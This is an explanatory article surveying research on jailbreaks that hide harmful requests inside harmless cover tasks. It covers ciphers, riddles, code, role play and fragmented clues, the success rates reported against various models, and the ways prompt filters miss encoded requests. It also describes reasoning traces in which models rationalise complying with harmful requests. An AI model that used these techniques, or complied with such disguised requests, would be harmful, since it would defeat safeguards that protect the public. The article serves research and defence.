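# Harmless tasks as cover for harmful requests to reasoning models

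## Refusal, reasoning models and the cover task

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. Some jailbreaks put the harmful request inside a harmless task, such as breaking a code, solving a puzzle or playing a role, so that a model that completes the whole task also answers the request.

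### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up languages, facts and oddities such as Morse code. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant, Constitutional AI, another model rates the answers using written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that both methods use the written safety rules only to produce the ratings, so the model never sees the rules and has to infer from examples what they allow.

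OpenAI's method teaches the rules directly. Its engineers put the relevant rules into the prompt and have a model write out reasoning and an answer that refer to them. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train on what remains, so the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a second model that has access to the rules scoring the answers.

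For years, refusal training taught models to judge the request and either comply or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this can be. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a technical question that stated no purpose, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to judge the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A severe violation gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless reply gets little. The change matters especially for disguised requests, because a disguise changes how the question looks far more than it changes the content of the answer.

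### What a reasoning model adds

An ordinary chat model begins its reply directly after the prompt, so its first few words commit it to helping or declining. A reasoning model writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the decision whether to refuse can come at the start of the chain of thought, at any point during it, or at the transition from reasoning to answer.

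The model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, as it does an answer, and computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. A word that appeared only in encoded form in the prompt may therefore appear in plain text a few lines into the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which presented o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, argued that reasoning would make models safer as well as more capable. On the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, where a higher score means more resistance, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still credits reasoning with helping models resist attempts to get round safety rules.

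### Counting jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt *P* that the model has learned to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt *P′*. Most later work uses essentially the same definition.

The attack success rate is the share of target requests (the harmful requests the attacker wants answered) that a judge finds the model complied with. The judge is usually another language model. Judges differ in what they count as compliance, so rates from different experiments are not always comparable.

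A high attack success rate is weak evidence that a cover task works unless the model refuses the same request when asked openly. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) put four forbidden requests plainly to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and several Llama models. They made each request 100 times per model, and the models refused every time. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, also kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while seldom refusing harmless ones. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the field and ran their own tests on two small models, conclude that firm refusal of plain requests does not imply resistance to jailbreaks.

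### Looking inside the model

Some of the evidence on disguised requests comes from measuring models' activations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These activations contain what the model has computed so far about that token and the text around it.

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens before it and takes information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest.

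A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and labels them, for instance as "harmful" or "harmless". Companies use such classifiers in live products. OpenAI, for example, added them to GPT-5.6 to catch cybersecurity abuse, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It matters when a probe reads the activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and found signs of harmful intent in the activations before the model began to reason. The paper acknowledges that a probe used at that point would miss an aim that emerges only during the reasoning.

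Researchers also look for directions. They average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

*v* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

How far a new activation points along *v* then serves as a measure of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that erasing such a direction from the activations of the chat models of its time largely disabled refusal, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct directions, so speaking of "the" refusal direction is a simplification.

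### The parts of a cover task

Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant not to discuss pizza. When a customer asks what pizza is like, the assistant politely refuses. Another customer writes that "qjaab" is a word with every letter moved one place forward in the alphabet, with *z* becoming *a*, and asks the assistant to move the letters back and then describe the result.

A prompt of this kind has three parts. The target request is what the customer actually wants, a description of pizza. The harmless task is the letter puzzle. The joining instruction, "describe the result", tells the assistant to describe the puzzle's solution. Without that instruction, the assistant would return only a single word. The forbidden word appears nowhere in the message, so a filter that searches for it finds nothing.

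Berezin and colleagues write the construction as *x\** = *x*_task + *E*(*u*), where *u* is the unsafe prompt, *E* an encoding that makes it look benign, and *x*_task the instructions for handling it. The term *x*_task combines the puzzle and the joining instruction, which are better kept separate because a cover task need not encode anything. The customer could ask the assistant to play a Neapolitan cook reading out the day's menu, with the word "pizza" in full view. The customer could also put the pizza question at the end of a long number puzzle, or scatter hints about dough, tomatoes and a hot oven through a long document and ask which dish they describe. In each case the model has legitimate work to do, but completing it means breaking the rule.

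Unlike a cover task, plain persuasion gives the assistant a reason to make an exception but no work to do, as when a customer claims to be a health inspector and says the information is urgent. Adversarial strings resemble cover tasks even less. They are runs of characters, meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker appends to an otherwise undisguised request. A search program finds them by trial, often with access to the model's internals. A cover task is readable, and writing one requires no such access. It does require a model that can do the task, since an assistant that cannot undo a letter shift cannot describe the result. Berezin and colleagues therefore made sure that every model could solve the simplest decoding tasks before they attacked it. These categories overlap, and role play in particular often contains a good deal of persuasion.

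### Where refusal can fail

To refuse the second customer, the assistant has to recover the word "pizza", recognize that the house rule covers it, and follow the rule. Models can do all of this. OpenAI published a chain of thought in which o1 received an improper request in a letter-shift cipher and was told not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the message in its reasoning, identified it as an attempt to get around the rules, and declined. OpenAI chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often models succeed.

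The sequence can fail at the start if the assistant begins answering before its activations mark the subject as pizza. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in two small chat models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tracked one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. When an attack rewrote the request as program code, the activations at the end of the prompt were close to those of harmless prompts along both directions. A moderate signal appeared once the model was writing its answer. The models could therefore tell harmful text from harmless text, but they did so too late to prevent the answer.

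The assistant may instead recover the word without judging it, treating "pizza" as the puzzle's solution and going on to describe it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a hundred harmful requests. Every model responded safely every time when the request was stated outright with no surrounding filler. When the models had to combine two fragments to work out the same request, the average rate of safe responses fell to 60%. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the drop, because the models pieced together harmless aims from similar fragments with high accuracy.

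In the remaining case, the assistant recovers the word, notes that the rule forbids the subject, and describes pizza anyway. *HauntAttack* (2025) records an example in which a reasoning version of Grok 3 was given an arithmetic exercise built around a forbidden subject. Its chain of thought mentioned the danger, then continued for the sake of the exercise. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, has labels for this kind of reasoning. In "intent rationalization", the reasoning settles on a charitable reading of what the user wants and treats it as permission to proceed. In "persona adoption", it takes on a character to whom the rule would not apply.

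Studies of activations give some support to the idea that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones across three model families. In successful role-play attacks, the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but shrank at the tokens where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes caused by the role play restored refusal, so the evidence is more than correlational.

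Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell these failures apart, because all of them end with a description of pizza. But they need different fixes. Better recognition of harmful subjects would not help an assistant that already recognises the subject and carries on.

### From role play to reasoning models

The earliest widely known jailbreaks were role plays. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users shared prompts such as "DAN", which told the model to play a character called DAN. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues tested such prompts on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, along with new ones, some of which wrote the request in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits. Their strongest attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they tested. They offered two explanations that researchers still use. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training misses forms of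 input that the model can read. The second, competing objectives, is that the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse.

More elaborate disguises followed in 2024. ArtPrompt drew the sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and CodeAttack turned the request into a program to complete. In January 2025, Berezin and colleagues argued that almost any decoding task would work in place of ArtPrompt's picture. Riddles and short Python programs often worked best against the six models they tested.

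During 2025, researchers began to design attacks, such as H-CoT, Mousetrap and AutoRAN, around the chain of thought of reasoning models. In October, in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed the harmful request at the end of long harmless puzzles. On a hundred requests, they report success rates of 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4 Mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. In the same tests, the three earlier methods reached between 44% and 69% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

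All four of those models have successors. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not separate cover tasks from other jailbreaks.

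## Decoding and riddle tasks that hide the forbidden words

A plain request for something forbidden contains words that reveal its purpose. A decoding task replaces those words with a cipher, a riddle or a short program. The model has to solve the task to understand the request, just as the shop's assistant had to undo the letter shift to read the word "pizza".

### From the puzzle to the answer

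Without the forbidden word, the prompt does not closely resemble the requests the model learned to refuse. If the model then works out the word, or enough of its meaning to continue, and uses it in the answer without comparing it with its rules, the request avoids the check that a plainly worded one would get.

Berezin and colleagues designed their attacks so that a model would use the solution without first writing it out, which they call implicit decoding. They propose that attention carries the meaning of the encoded characters into the answer as the model produces it. They did not examine activations, so this is a conjecture, though it fits the late signs of harmfulness that Chua and colleagues measured when an attack rewrote requests as code. A reasoning model that spells out the forbidden word in its chain of thought has another opportunity to refuse.

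### Mismatched generalisation

A model can read an encoded request and still fail to refuse it. Wei and colleagues traced this problem to the difference between pretraining data and safety training data. Pretraining text is vast and varied, and a large model learns from it to follow instructions in many forms, including some that nobody set out to teach. Safety training uses far less data, and probably contains few requests in formats as unnatural as Base64. The model can therefore follow instructions in formats where it hasn't learned to refuse harmful ones.

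A model is vulnerable to inputs that it can understand and act on but that its refusal training does not work on. It can be safe from a particular cipher either because its training covered that cipher or because it cannot read the cipher.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues encoded 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for the replies in Base64 too. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%. When the same requests were in plain text, GPT-4 had answered 3% and Claude v1.3 none. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not follow the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself close the gap between their abilities and their safety training, and might widen it, since each new ability adds to what the training has to cover.

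The evidence was indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data and outsiders could not check whether it contained encoded requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea as a form of overfitting, in which refusal becomes tied to the patterns seen in training. It also proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination.

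### A definition and a benchmark

Berezin and colleagues gave this class of attack a formal definition. A model *M* receives an input *x* from the set *X* of possible inputs and produces an output *y* with probability *P*(*y* | *x*). *S* is the set of unsafe outputs and *U* the set of unsafe prompts. The definition starts from a model that behaves well when asked openly:

*P*(*y* ∈ *S* | *u*) < *ε* for every *u* in *U*

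Here *ε* is a small threshold, so the line means that a plain unsafe prompt almost never gets an unsafe output. The encoded request *E*(*u*) lies outside *U*, and the attack prompt *x\** that contains it works if

*P*(*y\** ∈ *S* | *x\**) > *ε*

where *y\** is the model's output. This is a low bar, because any rate above the negligible one counts. The definition also treats an output that merely reveals the encoded content as a success, although decoding a word is a long way from giving instructions. The experiments used a stricter test. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, looked for detailed forbidden content, and it was right on 92% of the 100 samples that the researchers checked by hand.

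Their benchmark, PHRYGE, uses ten encodings: the Caesar, Vigenère and Atbash ciphers, Morse code, the phonetic alphabet, old phone-keypad spelling, Base64, binary, riddles and Python programs. It combines each encoding with four objectives (counterfeiting money, pirating a film, self-harm and writing a toxic message) at three levels of difficulty, which makes 120 prompts. The hardest level gives no hint, the middle one gives a partial hint, such as the name of the cipher, and the easiest states the solution. The targets were the six models from 2024 that had always refused the plain requests: GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3.5-Mini.

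Some version of the attack worked on every model. For each model and objective, the most successful prompt worked between 55% and 100% of the time, reaching 100% on all four objectives for Gemma 2, Mistral-Nemo and Phi 3.5. These rates reflect only the best of many variants. Across the ten encodings, the average success rate against GPT-4o ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the objective, the level and the wording.

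Simple letter ciphers generally worked less often than riddles and code tasks. When GPT-4o had no hints and the objective was film piracy, riddles worked 79% of the time and the Caesar cipher 9%. Berezin and colleagues suggest that riddles succeed because they convey meaning indirectly, with no explicit decoding step. Code did less well on GPT-4o in that test. But on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, the Python version worked 86% of the time against the same model, compared with 54% for Base64 and 3% for plain text.

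Two results suggest that hiding the word does not fully explain why these attacks succeed. At the easiest level, the prompt contains the solution, so the word is visible. GPT-4o never complied with the counterfeiting request at that level when the prompt attributed the words to someone else, but Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Nemo and Phi 3.5 complied about 80% of the time or more. The task and its wording must explain much of the attack's success on those three models. On JailbreakBench, an older attack that only rewords the request and leaves the telltale words visible reached an 82% success rate against GPT-4o, almost as high as the code task's.

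Berezin and colleagues call the attribution to someone else depersonalisation. The prompt asks what an expert would say on the subject instead of asking the model itself. On Llama-3.1-70B, this raised the average success rate for the piracy request without hints from 22% to 76%. On GPT-4o, it cut the rate for counterfeiting from 36% to 9%, which the paper attributes to training against well-known role plays such as DAN. That can't be the whole explanation, because depersonalisation raised the rate for toxic messages on the same model from 33% to 68%. The attacks also often worked without depersonalisation.

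### ArtPrompt and the picture that nobody needed

According to *ArtPrompt* (2024), models are bad at recognising pictures made of keyboard characters, so a word drawn that way does not set off a refusal. But they can often guess the word from the rest of the prompt, so they answer.

Berezin and colleagues think this explanation blames the picture format, specifically a model's inability to read text arranged spatially, and they reject it. They argue that ArtPrompt's instructions guided the model carefully enough through the decoding that it could interpret the hidden word, so a failure to read the picture cannot be the cause. They also cite their own earlier finding that language models generally fail to read such art as intended, which suggests that the format adds little. Their main evidence is that other encodings work at least as well. On the four models they tested with JailbreakBench,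 ArtPrompt reached 27% to 30%, while the Python version reached 74% to 91%.

That result shows that the attack does not depend on pictures, since it works better without them, but it does not show how the model identifies the word. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that GPT-4o reconstructed none of 50 ArtPrompt requests correctly, yet the attack still succeeded on 16% of them. Guessing from context would account for this, and it is the second half of ArtPrompt's own explanation. Berezin and colleagues concede that they did not separate decoding from contextual clues. To test this, they propose replacing the encoded word with random characters and measuring how often the attack still works.

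### Why better decoders are more exposed

CipherChat, published in 2023, sent chat models requests written in cipher. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), some of these ciphers succeeded almost every time in several areas of harm. Ciphers invented for the CipherChat paper failed, however, because the models of the time could not decode them.

A year later, models had begun to overcome that limit. Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request and 98% of those in ROT13, a 13-place letter shift that GPT-4 had mostly failed to follow in 2023. The attacks succeeded on only 10% of Base64 requests and 24% of ROT13 requests. They infer that developers had by then added well-known encodings to safety training. When the researchers used a cipher of their own, GPT-4o again decoded 98% of requests, but the attack succeeded on 40%.

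They then layered one cipher on another. GPT-4o still decoded 92% of requests in the easiest combination, and the success rate rose to 78%. The other three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1, decoded almost nothing, and layering produced no comparable rise for them. In the notation above, GPT-4o's *A* had grown to include layered ciphers, but its *R* had not.

A model's ability to decode a request does not directly determine whether it complies. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash read the same invented cipher about equally well, yet the attack succeeded on 40% of requests to GPT-4o and 66% to Gemini. Gemini also gave unsafe answers to 66% of requests written with each word reversed, even though it fully decoded only 8% of them, probably because a model can often guess the rest of a half-recovered sentence. Models rely on such guesses when decoding in general. When Handa and colleagues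 replaced ordinary sentences with random characters, decoding success fell by 23 percentage points on average.

Their results for the Llama models need more caution because each request included an extra sentence encouraging the model to answer. With that sentence alone, in plain text, Llama-3.1-8B complied 66% of the time, so the invented cipher explains less of its 88% compliance rate than it seems to. On GPT-4o, the extra sentence achieved nothing by itself.

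Small open models still have some protection against encoded requests because they cannot always decode them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 from its tests because none of its models could decode it, and left Llama-3.1-8B out of the Base64 test for the same reason. Two Qwen2.5 models that could decode Base64 gave noticeably harmful responses to about a fifth of 150 requests.

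### Encoded requests to models of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, simple ciphers no longer worked well on some commercial reasoning models. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that Base64 never succeeded against o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that a Caesar shift succeeded on 7% of requests to o4-mini and 1% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On DeepSeek-R1, both encodings worked on about half of requests.

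Stacking several ciphers worked much better, with success rates of 81% on o4-mini, 86% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 100% on DeepSeek-R1. That attack also added a role-play frame and tried new combinations after each failure, so these figures don't isolate the effect of stacking. A more controlled test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied the number of ciphers from one to six. As the number increased, the model recovered the original request less often, but the attack's success rate rose before it fell. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, because short stacks are familiar enough for the model to refuse and long ones are too hard for it to decode, so attacks succeed most often at intermediate lengths. With the model's reasoning mode on, the success rate peaked at three ciphers instead of two, and the peak was higher.

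*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) used 159 harmful requests to test whether an unfamiliar format alone gets a request past refusal or whether the meaning has to change too. In some prompts, a helper model rewrote the request as a genuine mathematical problem. In others, a fixed rule added mathematical notation to the original text but left the words readable. The rewritten requests succeeded 46% of the time on average, compared with 11% for those with added notation and 10% for the plain ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rewritten prompts also differed in length and structure, and the researchers tested added notation on only four of their eight models.

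Newer OpenAI models resisted better. The three kinds of mathematical problem succeeded on 13% to 32% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini. But Gemini 3 Flash, at 58% to 67%, was no more resistant than Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a second set of 100 requests, the rates for GPT-5 were higher, between 25% and 52%. GPT-5 Nano judged which attempts succeeded in all these tests, and no human checked its verdicts.

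On Claude 3.7 Sonnet the decorated requests succeeded less often than the plain ones, at most 3% of the time compared with 11%. A low rate like this might mean that the model recognised the harm, or only that it refuses anything in a strange format. Zhang and colleagues designed *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* to tell these apart. They sent harmful and matching harmless requests in the same encoding and calculated what they call the harm gap:

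*Δ* = *r*(harmful) − *r*(harmless)

where *r* is the share of requests refused. In plain text Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, for a gap of 0.82. When the researchers replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, it refused 99% of both and the gap vanished. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in that form but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test that sends only harmful requests would rate the two models almost equally safe. Much of Llama's trouble came from the instructions around the text: with the same instructions and ordinary letters, it already refused 83% of harmless requests. Both are small models from 2024, and the study makes no claim about larger ones. But the attack papers discussed here mostly report only the harmful side, so some of the progress they record could be over-refusal.

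Models have become much better at decoding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested the harder task of breaking cryptographic schemes. Five models' success rates on its main tier ranged from 65% for GLM-5.2 to 86% for Claude Mythos 5. The benchmark could not score GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work.

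Models don't always need to be told how to decode the hidden text. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) hid encoded instructions in the skill files that AI agents load to learn a task. This differs from a jailbreak by the user, but it requires the same decoding. When the researchers removed the agent's decoding tool and said only that a line was ciphertext, the success rate fell only from 47.5% to 46% on Muse-Glimmer-30B, but from 32% to 14% on Gemma-4-31B.

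### Why filters miss encoded requests

Many services also screen prompts with a separate filter. The simplest filters check for forbidden words, so a decoding task gets past them by hiding those words. Others use a classifier, often a small language model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, is a widely used example. Berezin and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on the JailbreakBench requests and recorded the share each caught.

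| Form of the request | Keyword filter | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 98% |
| Base64 | 0% | 61% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 0% | 35% |
| Python code | 0% | 7% |

Wei and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot detect a harmful message written in it, even though the larger model behind the filter can decode the message easily. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Such safeguards are expensive to run, and developers prefer small filters that can check every prompt quickly and cheaply.

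A classifier could also fail by registering the harmful content but still returning "safe". More training on verdicts might help with this failure, but will do nothing for a classifier that never recovered the meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases in two small classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe to recognise harmful content in each classifier's activations on plain text, then applied the same probe to encoded versions.

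Before controls for prompt length and other errors, the probe appeared to find harmful content under 17 of 19 encodings in one classifier and 12 in the other. Much of this apparent detection was false, partly because the harmful and harmless prompts in the test set differed in length and the probe was picking up that difference. After the controls, the clearest case in both classifiers was text with invisible characters inserted between the letters. For 7 or 8 of every 100 such prompts, the harmful content was detectable in the classifier's activations, but the classifier still let the prompt through. On true ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the probe results were not enough to establish whether the classifiers had decoded anything.

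The obvious fix is to decode the prompt before classifying it. Zhang and colleagues describe DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that recovers much of the lost protection this way. But the decoder has to recognise the encoding, and attackers can invent new ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite Fairoze and colleagues (2026), who start from the theoretical result that no filter substantially faster than the model it protects can separate adversarial from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze and colleagues built prompts that the main model could decipher but a fast filter could not, and got past four commercial systems and fourteen open classifiers.

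A filter that also checks the reply has an advantage, because the model may answer a coded question in plain language. Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests in various disguises to three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ran each exchange through the classifier that Anthropic uses in its products. For most of the jailbreaks, the classifier blocked nearly all the attempts. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests past it, but they made the answers noticeably less accurate.

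## Harmful aims that the model must piece together

The letter puzzle contains the word "pizza" in coded form, whereas the customer who scatters hints about dough, tomatoes and a hot oven through a long document never includes the word. No sentence in the message breaks the house rule, and the assistant has to infer the forbidden subject from the hints.

This is harder for a filter to catch than a cipher. A filter can undo a letter shift before it checks the text, but no decoder turns dough and tomatoes into pizza, so the filter would have to make the same inference as the model. Anthropic ran into this problem when testing an earlier version of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. Two broad kinds of attack still worked, and one broke harmful information into harmless-looking segments for the model to reassemble.

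### Finding, combining and judging

The assistant has to find the clues among pages of unrelated text, work out which dish they describe, and judge whether the rule covers it. The customer gets a description of pizza only if the assistant identifies the dish correctly and then fails to apply the rule. An assistant that misses the clue about the oven and concludes that the dish is a tomato salad also avoids the forbidden subject, so anyone who only counts forbidden answers would record it as obedient.

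As with ciphers, a model can look safe because it fails to work out the harmful aim, so an experiment on inferred harm has to measure separately whether the model can infer that aim.

### The same request, stated and inferred

Fu and colleagues designed their benchmark to keep the harmful aim fixed while changing how much the model had to infer. They took their 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and presented each one in four ways. The simplest version contained the request word for word. For the others, a helper model replaced the request with fragments:

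- two fragments that complete each other, as when one lists the ingredients of a pizza and the other describes the baking
- three fragments that form a sequence, in which each step depends on the one before
- four fragments that call for deduction, as when the reader must first work out that the dish comes from Naples before the remaining clues make sense

Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction, so the wording of the final question could not explain any difference. Each version came in three lengths. The shortest had no filler, and the other two scattered the material through about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. Each of the 15 models received 1,200 prompts.

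With no filler, the average share of safe responses was 100% for stated requests, 60% for two fragments, 54% for a sequence and 52% for deduction. At 64,000 tokens, it was 95% for stated requests and between 40% and 45% for the inferred ones. Most of the drop therefore appears without any filler for the model to search through. Fu and colleagues put the average gap between stated and inferred requests at 44 percentage points with no filler (95% confidence interval 40 to 48) and 53 points at both longer lengths.

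The small differences between the inferred versions are harder to interpret because the versions differ in both the number of fragments and how the fragments depend on each other. The figures therefore do not show that harder reasoning makes a model less safe.

The models also differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. The table gives each model's share of safe responses to inferred requests, averaged over the three fragmented versions.

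| Model | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 16% |
| All 15 models | 55% | 42% |

OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models were fairly safe until the text grew long. GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers about three-quarters of the time even without filler. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-4o-mini is a reasoning model, so the weakness does not depend on a chain of thought. GPT-5.2 did better, responding safely to 78% of inferred requests across all lengths, but OpenAI has released several models since.

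The gap appeared in all seven categories of harm. It was widest for cybercrime, where 98% of responses to stated requests were safe, compared with 33% for inferred ones. For harassment the figures were 97% and 62%.

Fu and colleagues moved the fragments to different regions of the text to test whether long texts cause trouble because models overlook the middle. Position made little difference to GPT-oss-120b, but that model responded safely 86% of the time when the fragments were side by side and only 68% when they were spread out. For GPT-oss-20b, the arrangement hardly changed the result.

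### Why poor comprehension does not explain the gap

A model might list the steps in a set of fragments without recognizing their purpose. To check this, Fu and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each request in the same subject area, split it up in the same way, and measured how often the model worked out the aim. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b identified the harmless aim 100% of the time, but only 40% of its responses to the matching harmful prompts were safe.

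The contrast was even larger for Gemini 3 Flash, which identified at least 95% of the harmless aims in every condition but, at 64,000 tokens, gave safe responses 2% of the time in both the two-fragment and the sequence versions. Both models could find and combine the fragments, which suggests that the failure lies in judging whether the combined aim is harmful. This evidence is indirect, because success with a harmless aim does not show how the model interpreted any particular harmful one.

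Another experiment supports the same reading. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins, which told the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. Safe responses to inferred requests rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Because such a reminder gives a model no new ability to recognise harm, the models could evidently already judge most of these aims but often didn't do so without it.

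Some of the improvement may reflect general suspicion rather than better judgement. With the reminder, GPT-5.2 refused 13% of a set of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 2%, and GPT-oss-20b refused 12%, up from 5%. But over-refusal fell slightly for GPT-4.1, the model whose safety improved most, so suspicion cannot be the whole explanation. More reasoning effort and extra safety training also reduced unsafe answers in the models Fu and colleagues tried, though neither closed the gap.

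### What counted as safe

All these percentages depend on a strict definition of "unsafe". A judge model compared each response with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which meant the response fully did what the request asked, counted as unsafe. A response that scored 4 could contain clearly prohibited material and still count as safe. The "safe" share therefore includes vague and incomplete answers along with refusals, and the true rate of worrying responses is probably higher. Three judge models gave identical scores about 96% of the time, so the scores are consistent, though not necessarily correct.

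The definition also affects the results for stated requests in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b retrieved a harmless request correctly only 75% of the time, even though the text contained it word for word. Its 99% safe rate on stated harmful requests at that length may therefore include some requests it never found.

The comparison is also weak because stated and inferred requests differ in how much information they give the model, as well as in how openly they express the aim. The fragments could include technical details that a bare request lacks, so a model that describes the whole procedure may be doing little more than putting those details in order.

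Fu and colleagues used a second model to check all 300 sets of fragments. It found no fragment that contained a complete request, but 54% of the sets had at least one fragment with some sign of danger. The models' failure to refuse is more striking for those sets because the fragments themselves contained a warning.

The main pattern held when Fu and colleagues extended the test to all 520 AdvBench requests on three models. It also held on 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, although the gap was small without filler. In that case, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 97% of stated HarmBench requests and 92% to 96% of inferred ones. At 64,000 tokens, it responded safely to 91% of stated requests and 68% to 71% of inferred ones.

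### When the attacker combines the answers

In these experiments, the model received every fragment in one conversation. A more patient user could ask about dough in one conversation, tomato sauce in another and ovens in a third, then combine the answers. The assistant would not have enough information in any of those conversations to infer that the subject was pizza.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes an early form of this strategy. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part of a job to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, gives the simple but harmful part to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them, and combines the results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that splitting a task in this way requires no jailbreak, since each question is harmless on its own.

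### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that used split tasks. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. An agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out many steps on its own. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

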